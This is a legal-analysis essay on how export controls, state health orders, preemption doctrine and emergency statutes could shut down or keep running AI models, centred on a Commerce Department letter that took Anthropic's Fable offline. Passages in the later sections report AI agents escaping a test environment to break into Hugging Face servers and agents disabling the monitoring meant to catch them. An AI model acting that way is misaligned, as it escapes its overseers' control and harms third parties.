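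The bureau has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before issuing a broader public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that those letters concern particular customers. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

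The letter's terms allowed Anthropic to keep serving American citizens and permanent residents and to apply for a license to serve everyone else. In practice, it worked as a closure order because the company could not separate the two groups in an evening. Like a mine inspector's order, it took effect without a judge's approval.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. The first is a section of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

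### Is using a model an export?

The government's case is easiest to make for a model's weights. Anthropic would be exporting technology if it sent them to someone abroad, and the regulations would treat showing them to a foreign national in California as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But ordinary users never receive the weights; they send a question to a data center and get an answer back. As Rozenshtein points out, a control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the bypass.

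To extend the controls to ordinary users, the government can argue that some of a model's answers are exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. A model that explains to someone in another country how to build such a tool may therefore be exporting technology. If the filters cannot reliably stop those answers, blocking all foreign access could be a reasonable precaution.

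Another argument depends on distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* predicts that the government will argue that access to a model is therefore equivalent to releasing its technology. Anthropic would find this awkward to deny, because it has often warned that Chinese developers copy its models' abilities this way.

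The bureau's past positions suggest the opposite. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, it said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In 2016 it added that potential access to technology is not by itself a release. The regulations also exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, although a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation raises a similar problem, because someone can partly reproduce a model by training another one on its outputs.

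In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. That suggests many members thought the bureau lacked this power. The military intelligence rule is also an odd basis for an order that applied to a programmer in Toronto.

The government's best argument seems to be the one about the models' answers, because export law has long covered technical information as well as machines. But Lutnick required a license for the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. The government could have lost an ordinary challenge to an agency's decision because of that gap.

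### What a judge could still review

Section 4821(a) of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts "the functions exercised under this subchapter" from the Administrative Procedure Act's (APA) rules on rulemaking and judicial review, with two exceptions, one of which covers civil penalties. A judge therefore could not have used the APA to set the letter aside as arbitrary or to suspend it under section 705.

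A company can still argue that officials acted ultra vires, meaning outside the power Congress gave them. The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how hard that argument is to win. The Commerce Department had placed a Chinese spinning mill on a list of companies that generally may not receive American exports, after concluding that the mill used forced labor. The mill denied this and asked for an injunction.

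The judges required the mill to show that the department had plainly violated a specific prohibition that was "clear and mandatory", not just that it had misinterpreted the statute. They compared such a claim to "a Hail Mary pass", a long and desperate throw in American football. They refused to examine the evidence of forced labor, and they gave officials extra deference because the case concerned foreign policy. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and four years later he wrote the ruling that upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic.

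Most objections to the Fable letter would do badly under this test. The advisory opinions are not statutory prohibitions, and the judges doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could support an ultra vires claim. The court also gave no weight to a pending bill that the mill had cited as evidence of what the department could not yet do, and a court would probably treat the Remote Access Security Act the same way. The Export Control Reform Act also lets the Secretary take "any other action as is necessary" to carry it out, unless another law prohibits that action. A judge who thought Lutnick had misread the export rules might still have to leave his order in place.

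Moloney (2025) argues in *BIS Meets Loper Bright* that *Loper Bright* threatens the bureau because the bureau relies on broad terms such as "national security". But the Supreme Court based that decision on the APA's section on judicial review, which does not apply here. Judges may read export law more skeptically because of the decision, but it does not remove the exemption.

A more promising argument is that Lutnick skipped a step Congress required. On June 18 four House members, two from each party, asked him whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process for identifying an emerging technology, and on what basis he could bypass it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). If the statute required that process even before a temporary control, the requirement would be much closer to the kind of clear command that judges enforce.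 Kessler's testimony that there had been no interagency review would then help the challenger, though he was comparing the directive letter with license applications. The government would answer that the military intelligence rule supported the order on its own.

Constitutional claims survive the exemption too, because courts do not read a statute as barring them unless Congress is very clear. Anthropic could have argued, as the wind farm company Ralls did, that officials never showed it their unclassified evidence. It said on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass. If it had won, Anthropic would probably have received the evidence and a chance to reply, but it largely got both through the talks.

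A retaliation claim would have been harder to win than the one against the Pentagon, because officials could cite a technical report from a company that had invested in Anthropic, and they lifted the restrictions once Anthropic had changed its safeguards. Evidence for retaliation included Hegseth's online celebration of the export controls and the fact that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

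### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic did not sue over the letter, but its customer Legion LegalTech did, filing *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in federal court in Washington on June 23. The company, based in San Jose, California, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It had built the software on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada.

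The company called its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that AI was advancing too fast for the company ever to regain the ground it lost during a suspension. It asked the judge to vacate the directive and to block its enforcement during the case.

Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The last of these, the law behind most economic sanctions, forbids the President to restrict "informational materials", which Legion contended included Fable. But Lutnick had relied on the export-control act, which has no such limit and bars the APA claim. To win,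 Legion would probably have had to show that the directive exceeded the export-control act itself, under the same test that the Chinese mill failed.

Legion had a better chance of establishing standing. The government could have argued that Anthropic, not Lutnick, cut off American users, since the letter left the company free to serve them. But the Supreme Court rejected a similar objection in the census case, *Department of Commerce v. New York*, holding that plaintiffs can sue over harm caused by a third party's predictable reaction to government action. Anthropic's reaction was easy to predict because it had no other quick way to obey. Legion's case also didn't depend on predictability alone, since the letter directly covered its Canadian developers.

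Legion also had to show that winning would probably restore its access. A ruling against the government would not have required Anthropic to restore it, but Anthropic had said it wanted to bring Fable back as soon as possible, and Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model. If Anthropic had decided to retire Fable, a customer's suit would probably have failed on this requirement.

### Why the case ended without a ruling

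Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Once the controls were gone, a judge had no order left to block, and Legion was not seeking damages, which might have allowed the case to continue. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

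If Legion had continued the case, the government would have asked the judge to dismiss it as moot. Legion could have replied that officials could still issue the order again, citing Lutnick's reservation on June 26 and Kessler's remark in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate. But officials would have answered that they withdrew the order because Anthropic had fixed the problem, not because Legion had sued.

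Courts also sometimes decide a dispute that has ended if it was too short to litigate and is likely to recur. An order that lasted less than three weeks easily meets the first condition. To meet the second, Legion would have had to show that it was likely to lose access again. A general fear that the government might restrict some other developer's model would not normally be enough.

Suing over the export letter might not have brought Fable back any sooner. In March, Lin took 17 days to grant Anthropic an injunction against the Pentagon. At that pace, if Anthropic had sued on Monday, June 15, the ruling would have come on July 2, a day after Fable returned. A temporary restraining order could have come sooner, but a judge would have had to grant it against a national security order with almost no evidence about the bypass.

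Anthropic therefore had little reason to sue. Its legal claim was weak, and officials wanted a quick settlement because a long ban might have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. To get its models back, Anthropic accepted a stricter filter and closer government testing. The episode shows that a company can lose a model for weeks, and agree to new conditions to get it back, without a judge ever considering the government's reasons. A court might still have rejected the letter if Anthropic had sued.

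### If Anthropic had refused, or the order had been permanent

If Anthropic had kept serving everyone, Commerce officials would have had to seek penalties or an injunction while the model stayed online. They could also have sent letters to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud services offered the model.

The act allows civil fines of $300,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. If officials had counted each foreign user as a separate violation, Anthropic could have faced $3 billion in fines for 10,000 users. Willful violators can also be imprisoned for up to 20 years.

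Refusing, however, would have given Anthropic a fuller hearing in court. The government can impose a civil penalty under the act only after a formal agency hearing, and the company can then seek ordinary review under the APA. In a criminal trial, prosecutors would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that an export took place. Anthropic could then have fully argued that remote use is not an export, which it could hardly do while complying with the letter. But few executives would risk prison to test a legal theory, and a court might have ruled against them. Meanwhile, the public would have had to rely on Anthropic's judgment that the bypass was harmless.

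A permanent order would probably not have kept the models offline for everyone. With a few months to prepare, Anthropic could have checked users' citizenship or residence and reopened the service to Americans. The dispute would then have concerned its foreign customers and staff, whose exclusion would have been a large loss but not a complete closure. Customers like Legion would have had to move their work to developers who passed the check.

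A challenger's case would also have grown stronger with time. It would not have become moot, and the lost income would have grown large enough to count as irreparable even for a company of Anthropic's size. The government would have found it harder to justify an "interim" control that had lasted two years without the public process the House members asked about. It might have fixed that problem by publishing a general rule for all models with similar abilities, including those of Anthropic's competitors. The exemption would still have kept judges from reviewing whether the danger justified the rule.

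## If a state ordered an AI system to stop

The Commerce Department could take Fable offline with a single letter because a federal export law gave it the authority. States do not control exports, but they have long had the power to keep dangerous products away from their residents. A state that used this power against an AI model would probably survive the preemption arguments that defeated Vermont and Michigan, because Congress has passed no AI safety law that would conflict with the order. The state would have more trouble if it tried to stop the model outside its borders, or if a federal official ordered the developer to keep the model running.

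Suppose Ohio passes a law that lets its health director ban any AI model that could help someone cause mass casualties. State testers find that a model made in California gives usable instructions for producing a nerve agent. The director hears the developer's side, explains her findings in writing and gives the company seven days to stop providing the model to anyone in Ohio. The developer asks a federal judge for an injunction. Because it has already had a hearing, it argues that Ohio had no power to act at all.

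### What federal law could displace the order?

To claim express preemption, the developer needs a federal statute that bars states from regulating the safety of AI models, and no such statute exists. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that Congress had still not regulated AI by November 2026.

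The nearest substitute is Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. It overrides inconsistent state laws but covers only information that someone else provides. The developer could argue that its model merely rearranges text other people wrote, but a judge would probably answer that the model composed the instructions itself.

Field preemption would not help the developer either. Federal officials license and inspect reactors and set the rules for running them, but they do nothing comparable for AI models. Export controls concern foreigners' access, and a developer's promise to let federal officials test its models is voluntary.

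The developer might reply that Congress left AI alone on purpose, so that the industry could grow. Oil companies argued something similar in *Puerto Rico v. Isla Petroleum* (1988). They claimed that Congress had left a free market when it ended federal price controls on oil, and that Puerto Rico therefore could not regulate gasoline. The Supreme Court disagreed. "There is no federal pre-emption *in vacuo*," it wrote, meaning that state law gives way only to an actual federal law.

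The main difference between an AI model and a reactor or pipeline is that no federal agency has licensed the model or found it safe. Vermont's legislators tried to hide their fear of radiation because Congress had reserved that subject for federal regulators. Ohio's director can write openly that she is stopping the model because it is dangerous, and in doing so she contradicts only the developer's judgment.

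Conflict preemption fails for a similar reason. No federal law requires the developer to serve people in Ohio, so it can obey the order without breaking federal law. Obstacle preemption requires a purpose that Congress or an agency with legal authority has adopted. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued the maker of a boat engine after its propeller killed his wife. The manufacturer argued that it was protected from the suit because the Coast Guard had considered requiring propeller guards and decided against it. The Court disagreed, because declining to impose a rule is different from deciding that nobody else may impose one.

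If Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, near Dayton, uses the model, Ohio cannot order the Air Force to stop, because states may not regulate the federal government's own operations. The Supreme Court once applied this principle to stop Maryland from requiring a mail truck driver to have a driver's license. A judge could exempt the base and leave the rest of the order in force.

The developer might also argue that banning a leading American model interferes with foreign affairs by helping China. In the Line 5 case, the judge could point to a treaty with Canada about that kind of pipeline and to objections from both governments. No treaty guarantees access to an American chatbot, and a general wish to stay ahead of a rival is a much weaker basis for preemption than the agreements in *Garamendi*. Ohio would be more vulnerable to this challenge if it banned only Chinese models to punish China. In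 *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Court struck down a Massachusetts law against state purchases from companies that did business in Burma, because Congress had given the President control over sanctions on that country.

### Stopping a model beyond the state's borders

While Congress does nothing, the developer's most natural argument rests on the dormant Commerce Clause, which applies without a federal statute. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court made such challenges harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs born to sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, and producers said the ban would force them to change how they raised pigs across the country.

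No justice accepted that a state law is automatically invalid because it changes how people do business elsewhere. The Court also dismissed, by five votes to four, the producers' claim that the law's burden on trade outweighed its benefits. The five justices in the majority disagreed about why, and most of the Court still thinks a judge can strike down a law whose burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

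Ohio's order would do well under this test. About 3.5 percent of Americans live in Ohio, so the developer would lose a small share of its customers, while the state would be trying to prevent a massacre. The leading developers are all based in other states, but that would not matter much. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Court let Maryland bar oil producers from running gas stations because the law gave local producers no advantage, even though every producer affected came from another state.

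The developer might find it hard to cut off one state. It could refuse accounts with Ohio billing addresses and block connections that appear to come from Ohio, but users can easily disguise their location, and a company in Indiana may have built the model into software it sells in Cleveland. If the developer turned the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable in June, the order would have a national effect. That may not be enough to defeat the order, because the pork producers also complained that they could not keep supplies for California separate, and they lost.

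An order to stop running the model anywhere would be much more vulnerable to a court challenge. It would prevent a data center in Texas from serving a customer in Florida. The Court in *Ross* left room to strike down a law that directly controls transactions between people who have no connection with the state, as an Illinois law on corporate takeovers could have done.

Ohio can most easily defend an order that applies only within Ohio, but that order does the least to protect the people who live there. Someone could get a nerve-agent recipe from the system in Michigan and drive to Ohio. A model that breaks into computers can attack a hospital in Cleveland from a server in Virginia. California has a stronger position against the many developers that work there, because it can regulate what they do on its territory. But a developer might train and run its models in data centers elsewhere,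 or move its offices.

### What a federal AI statute would change

A new federal statute could end Ohio's advantage or protect the state's power, depending on the wording of a few lines.

| What Congress might enact | Likely effect on Ohio's order |
|---|---|
| A ban on state regulation of AI safety | Express preemption blocks the order, as it blocked Michigan's notice on Line 5 |
| A federal license to run powerful models, with no mention of state law | A judge has to infer what Congress wanted; the more detailed the federal rules, the weaker Ohio's case |
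| The same license, with a clause saving stricter state safety laws | The field stays open to Ohio, but the order can still fail if it conflicts with a specific federal decision |
| A clause that expressly saves state orders to suspend a model | The order almost certainly survives preemption, though limits on its reach outside Ohio remain |

The Clean Air Act lets states set stricter limits than the federal government on pollution from factories and power plants, but it bars them from setting their own emission standards for new cars, apart from a special arrangement for California and the states that copy it. A car company sells the same model everywhere and wants one set of rules, while a power plant stays in one place. AI developers would say that their models are like cars in this respect.

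A federal law can preempt state law even if it contains a clause preserving state law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver hurt in a crash sued Honda under local law because her 1987 car had no airbag. The federal car safety act said that complying with a federal standard did not exempt a company from common-law liability. But the Transportation Department had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of protection, partly to build public acceptance of them. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that the lawsuit conflicted with the department's decision and that the clause did not prevent ordinary conflict preemption.

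The same thing could happen to Ohio. Suppose Congress preserves stricter state laws, and a federal agency then decides that a model should stay available with a filter for chemical weapons content because security researchers need the model. A developer could argue that Ohio's order to suspend the model defeats that decision. A state that wants to keep its power to suspend a model should therefore ask Congress to mention suspensions explicitly and say whether a federal approval overrides them.

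### The President's order and the litigation task force

President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which he signed on December 11, 2025, declared a policy of maintaining American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. On January 9, 2026, the Attorney General carried out one of the order's instructions in a memo on the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the President's policy. The memo lists the grounds as unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce, preemption by existing federal regulations, and anything else that makes a law unlawful.

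The executive order would give the developer in Ohio the President's support, but not a new legal argument. The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, so a President can override state law only when one of these authorizes it.

In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), President George W. Bush instructed state courts to obey an international court's ruling in favor of Mexican prisoners who had not learned of their right to contact their consulate. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court held that the President could not create that duty alone. The Court applied the same idea to federal officers' policy preferences in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), where Kansas had prosecuted unauthorized immigrants for using other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms. Federal law takes priority, the Court wrote, "not the criminal law enforcement priorities or preferences of federal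 officers".

The executive order itself also suggests that the President's signature is not enough to preempt state AI laws, since it directed White House officials to prepare a bill that would do so.

A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation only on subjects that Congress has let it regulate. The executive order asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national standard for AI disclosures that would displace conflicting state laws. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that the commission could not broadly bar states from regulating internet providers after it had given up its own authority to regulate those providers. The commission would have to find a statute that gives it power over AI models before it could stop Ohio from suspending one.

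The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with burdensome AI laws. That threat could work even where preemption fails, because a governor who expects to lose hundreds of millions of dollars might, without any court ruling, tell the health director to leave the model alone.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

The federal government has already joined one developer's case against a state. A Colorado law, SB24-205, imposes disclosure, reporting and prevention duties on companies that make or use AI for decisions such as who gets a mortgage, a job or a place at a university. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on April 9, 2026. The government moved to join the case about two weeks later, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026).

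The government claims that Colorado's law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. According to the department, the law requires companies to prevent unintended differences in how their products affect people of different races and sexes, but exempts discrimination meant to increase diversity. The announcement does not mention preemption, which makes sense if the department's lawyers saw little federal AI law that could displace Colorado's.

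The claim would help little against Ohio, because an order about nerve agents does not classify anyone by race or sex. The developer could still argue that Ohio had singled it out, but a state usually needs only a rational reason to treat two companies differently, and a failed safety test would be one.

Colorado and its opponents agreed to pause enforcement. This gave xAI much of what a preliminary injunction would have, and no judge had to decide whether the company was likely to win. States sometimes accept a pause because it avoids an early defeat and gives legislators time to amend the law. Ohio's director could hardly agree to one if she believed someone might use the model to make a nerve agent in the meantime.

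### Asking a judge to stop a developer

If Ohio had no law that let an official suspend a model, its attorney general would have to sue the developer under general laws on nuisance or unfair business practices. The model would keep running while the case went on, and the state would have to prove its claims. Two suits filed in San Francisco Superior Court in November 2026 take this approach.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over a July incident in which the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its conduct is a public nuisance. He wants a court order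 that makes OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. That is less than a shutdown, though a judge could set conditions that some models fail to meet.

OpenAI's spokesperson answered that every major AI lab faces the same problem and that the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. Those steps would support an argument in court that the danger has passed and an injunction is unnecessary. But the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to turn off the monitoring meant to catch them.

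OpenAI can also argue that it did not create a public nuisance. Under California law, a public nuisance must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people at once, and the July attack hit one company. But California courts have applied public nuisance law to products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held paint manufacturers responsible for lead in older homes because they had promoted the paint while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta will probably argue that OpenAI also knew of the danger and that the attack was only the first sign of a wider threat.

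Preemption would help OpenAI no more than it would help the developer in Ohio. OpenAI could not even use it to move the case to federal court, because a federal defense alone is not grounds for doing so.

Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked for much more. They want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices the complaint calls unlawful:

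- letting AI systems repeatedly improve themselves;
- trying to build AI as capable as people, or a superintelligence that surpasses them;
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that their developers may lose control of.

The companies will probably begin by disputing the nonprofits' right to sue. Under this law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property to sue. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to address the threat from AI, and California's Supreme Court accepted a similar claim from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). A federal court would be less receptive, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in 2024 that a group cannot gain standing simply by spending money to oppose what a defendant does.

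The next, stronger defense is that no statute prohibits building a superintelligence. To call a practice unlawful, the plaintiffs usually have to find another law that it breaks. Hacking is already illegal, although the companies would say that nobody intended their agents to do it. The plaintiffs can instead call building a superintelligence unfair or a nuisance, but that would ask one judge to decide whether an entire industry may continue. California judges can decline an injunction when a case would draw them into complex economic policy that belongs to the legislature or an agency. The companies also have the free-speech defense available to any developer that a government tries to shut down.

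The state has a procedural advantage that the nonprofits lack. When a California statute provides for injunctions and the government shows that it will probably win, the court presumes that harm to the public outweighs harm to the defendant. This presumption helped the state in a 2020 case against Uber and Lyft, also in San Francisco. A judge ordered both companies to stop classifying their drivers as contractors, and they prepared to suspend service across California. An appeals court let them continue during the appeal, then upheld the injunction in October. Twelve days later, before the injunction took effect, voters approved a ballot measure that exempted the companies.

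A lawsuit may also change a developer's behavior before a court rules. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June and asked a judge in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled by mid-November. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Reuters report, a company spokesperson told Reuters that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after Florida's request and would not resume until it had added safeguards. The spokesperson did not have to say whether the request caused the pause, and a company that stops voluntarily can start again when it likes.

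### The coal plant that could not close

So far the developer has argued that federal law leaves it free to ignore Ohio's order. Federal officials could strengthen its case by ordering it to keep the model running. The developer could then no longer obey both governments, and a valid federal order would prevail. The Department of Energy has issued such orders to coal plants since May 2025.

The J.H. Campbell plant in West Olive, Michigan, was due to close on May 31, 2025. Michigan's utility regulator and MISO, the regional grid operator, had approved the closure, and the owner, Consumers Energy, had found a natural gas plant to replace Campbell. On May 23, the Secretary of Energy ordered Campbell to stay available.

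He acted under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the Secretary require a plant to generate electricity when the Secretary "determines that an emergency exists" (quoted in Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed*). An order that may conflict with environmental law lasts at most 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it. The statute also protects an owner from environmental penalties for pollution that the order makes unavoidable.

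The Secretary relied on a forecast that the region faced an "elevated risk" of shortages in the summer of 2025 under certain conditions. The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026) calls this thin evidence, because the forecast was meant to help states and grid operators plan and did not show that the region needed any particular plant. When the 90 days ran out, the Secretary issued another order, then several more. The department sent similar orders to plants in Washington, Indiana and Colorado, according to Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026).

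Michigan had expected closing an old coal plant to save customers nearly $600 million. The plant stayed open, and Consumers Energy had reported at least $180 million in costs by the end of March 2026, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Attorney General Team to Argue Before Federal Appeals Court Challenging DOE Order* (2026). By November the company put its spending above $300 million, Walton (2026) reported in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*. In May, the company's lawyer told judges that the net costs were $43 million, which the challengers disputed, according to Canary Media.

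Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and environmental organizations challenged the first order in the D.C. Circuit in July 2025. The judges heard the case on May 15, 2026. Michigan argued that the power covers only imminent emergencies with no other solution. Judge Robert Wilkins tested that position by asking whether climate change is an emergency, since many people would call it one even though the worst harm lies in the future.

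All three judges ruled against the department on September 11. They held that section 202(c) applies when a risk of substantial harm calls for immediate action by the department "in particular, as opposed to by the states", as quoted in the Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*. The department had shown only a "mere possibility" of a shortfall, without saying how severe or likely it was or when and where it might happen. Ensuring a region has enough power plants is largely the states' job, and the department could not take it over by calling a long-term concern an emergency.

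The order that the judges vacated had expired more than a year earlier. The Department of Energy asked for a rehearing on October 26, with support from West Virginia and 12 other states. Such a request normally delays the formal effect of an appeals court's ruling. On November 13, while the request was pending, the department issued its seventh order, which keeps the plant available until February 12, 2027, according to Planet Detroit's *Federal energy officials order Campbell coal plant to keep running through February* (2026). On December 7, the Michigan Department of Attorney General announced in *Federal Court Denies DOE Rehearing on Campbell Coal Plant Order* (2026) that the court had refused to rehear the case. The Department of Energy can still ask the Supreme Court to intervene, and the challengers may have to use the ruling to contest the newer orders one by one.

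Michigan won unanimously, but the plant was still available 18 months after it was supposed to shut. The official who wanted it open could renew an order every 90 days, but the court took almost 14 months to rule on the first one. If a federal official had the same power over AI models, Ohio could win every case and the model could still stay in use for more than a year.

Ohio could cite the ruling against a federal official who claimed that the country faced an emergency without the model. A developer could also cite it against a federal agency that used emergency powers to shut a model down because of a merely possible catastrophe. The judges were interpreting one statute on electricity, and another law might define an emergency more loosely. An agency would still be wise to describe the harm it fears, how likely that harm is and why the agency cannot wait.

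### Could Washington order a developer to keep serving?

No federal law gives an official a power over AI models like the one in section 202(c). The closest is the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War. It lets the President require companies to fill orders he considers necessary for national defense before other work. This power lapses unless Congress renews it periodically.

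In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the company's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Officials also threatened to exclude the company as a supply chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth chose exclusion, so no court considered whether he could have compelled the company to supply Claude on his terms.

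He would have had a good argument for priority access to the existing product, since the act exists for that purpose. A demand to retrain Claude without its safeguards would have been more doubtful. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that a version of Claude that would run autonomous weapons was a product it had never made. The Pentagon would have replied that it wanted the same software with two contract terms removed.

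That dispute would matter less in Ohio, because the developer already sells the model and wants to keep selling it. Suppose the Pentagon places a priority order for the model on behalf of contractors near Wright-Patterson. The developer cannot both fill that order and obey the health director, so the federal order would preempt hers for those contractors. The act also protects a company from damages and penalties for complying with a federal order, so Ohio could not fine the developer for serving those contractors.

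Ohio could challenge the priority order, but it would have a harder case than Michigan had. The Federal Power Act requires an emergency, while the Defense Production Act lets the President act when he considers it necessary or appropriate for national defense, which the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. Judges rarely second-guess that kind of decision. The President has less freedom to keep the model available to everyone, because he must find that something is scarce and critical before he controls its distribution across the general market. Students and small businesses in Ohio would therefore probably remain without access.

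The government has come close to using the act this way before. In April 2020, as COVID-19 spread through meatpacking plants and forced some to close, President Trump signed an order under the act to keep meat processors operating. It gave the Secretary of Agriculture authority to issue binding instructions. When the families of workers who died at a plant in Iowa sued Tyson Foods, the company said it had been acting under federal direction. An appeals court disagreed in *Buljic v. Tyson Foods* (2021), finding that officials had encouraged Tyson to stay open but had not directed it to. A developer that defied Ohio would likewise need an actual federal order, and a phone call of support from a White House adviser would not be enough.

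## How a statute can make a shutdown order hold during review

The D.C. Circuit took almost 14 months to rule on a challenge to the first order that kept the Campbell coal plant open. The Line 5 pipeline kept running for five years while Enbridge and Michigan argued largely about which court should hear their dispute. Much of this delay comes from the general rules for suing governments. When Congress creates a power to close something, it can replace those rules with stricter ones, as it has for mines, nuclear plants, wartime prices and failed banks.

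| Law | Effect on an official order | What the owner can still claim, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Mine Act, imminent-danger orders | The order binds at once, and nobody may suspend it temporarily | Cancellation by a review commission, if the operator applies within 30 days, and then an appeal to a federal court |
| Hobbs Act, nuclear licensing | Only a federal appeals court may review the order | Suspension or cancellation, if a party to the licensing proceeding files within 60 days |
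| Emergency Price Control Act of 1942 | Only one special court may review a price cap, and it may not suspend the cap temporarily | Cancellation, if the seller protests to the price administrator within 60 days and sues within 30 days of a refusal |
| Federal bank law, 12 U.S.C. 1821(j) | No court may restrain the agency that winds up a failed bank | Money or property, through a claim to that agency and then a fresh decision by a federal judge |

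### Orders that bind at once

An imminent-danger order in a mine takes effect before anyone has reviewed it, so the U.S. Code's *Title 30—Mineral Lands and Mining* requires the inspector to put the order in writing, sign it, and describe the dangerous conditions in detail. Miners' representatives can ask the review commission to restore an order that an inspector has lifted.

On July 12, 1990, an inspector at a Utah coal mine examined a diesel scoop, a 20-ton hauling vehicle whose driver could see little on one side. In one test, a miner walking four feet from the scoop stayed out of the driver's sight for about 24 feet. The inspector ordered the mine's two scoops out of service. The owner, Utah Power & Light, had a hearing a week later and lost. The order stayed in effect until September 7, after the company had modified the scoops. On October 31, 1991, the Federal Mine Safety and Health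 Review Commission canceled the order in *Secretary of Labor v. Utah Power & Light Company* (1991) because the danger had not been imminent.

The commissioners accepted the test results but pointed out that the tests did not reflect how people actually worked. The company had recently fitted brighter lights to the scoops, put flashing lights on its pickup trucks and changed its traffic rules. About 15 earlier accidents had caused no injury that needed more than first aid. The commissioners held that an imminent danger must have a reasonable potential to kill or seriously injure someone "within a short period of time".

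The company therefore had a hearing in seven days but waited more than 15 months to win. A quick hearing helps much less if the first judge gets it wrong and the appeal has no deadline. Inspectors also have considerable discretion. In 2016 the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission upheld an order removing a scraper from service because the inspector had reasonably believed the scraper was an imminent danger.

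An AI developer could make Utah Power & Light's argument if evaluators had tested a model without the filters that ordinary users face. The argument would be weaker for AI because attackers deliberately search for a model's weaknesses, while nobody at the mine was looking for the scoop's blind spot.

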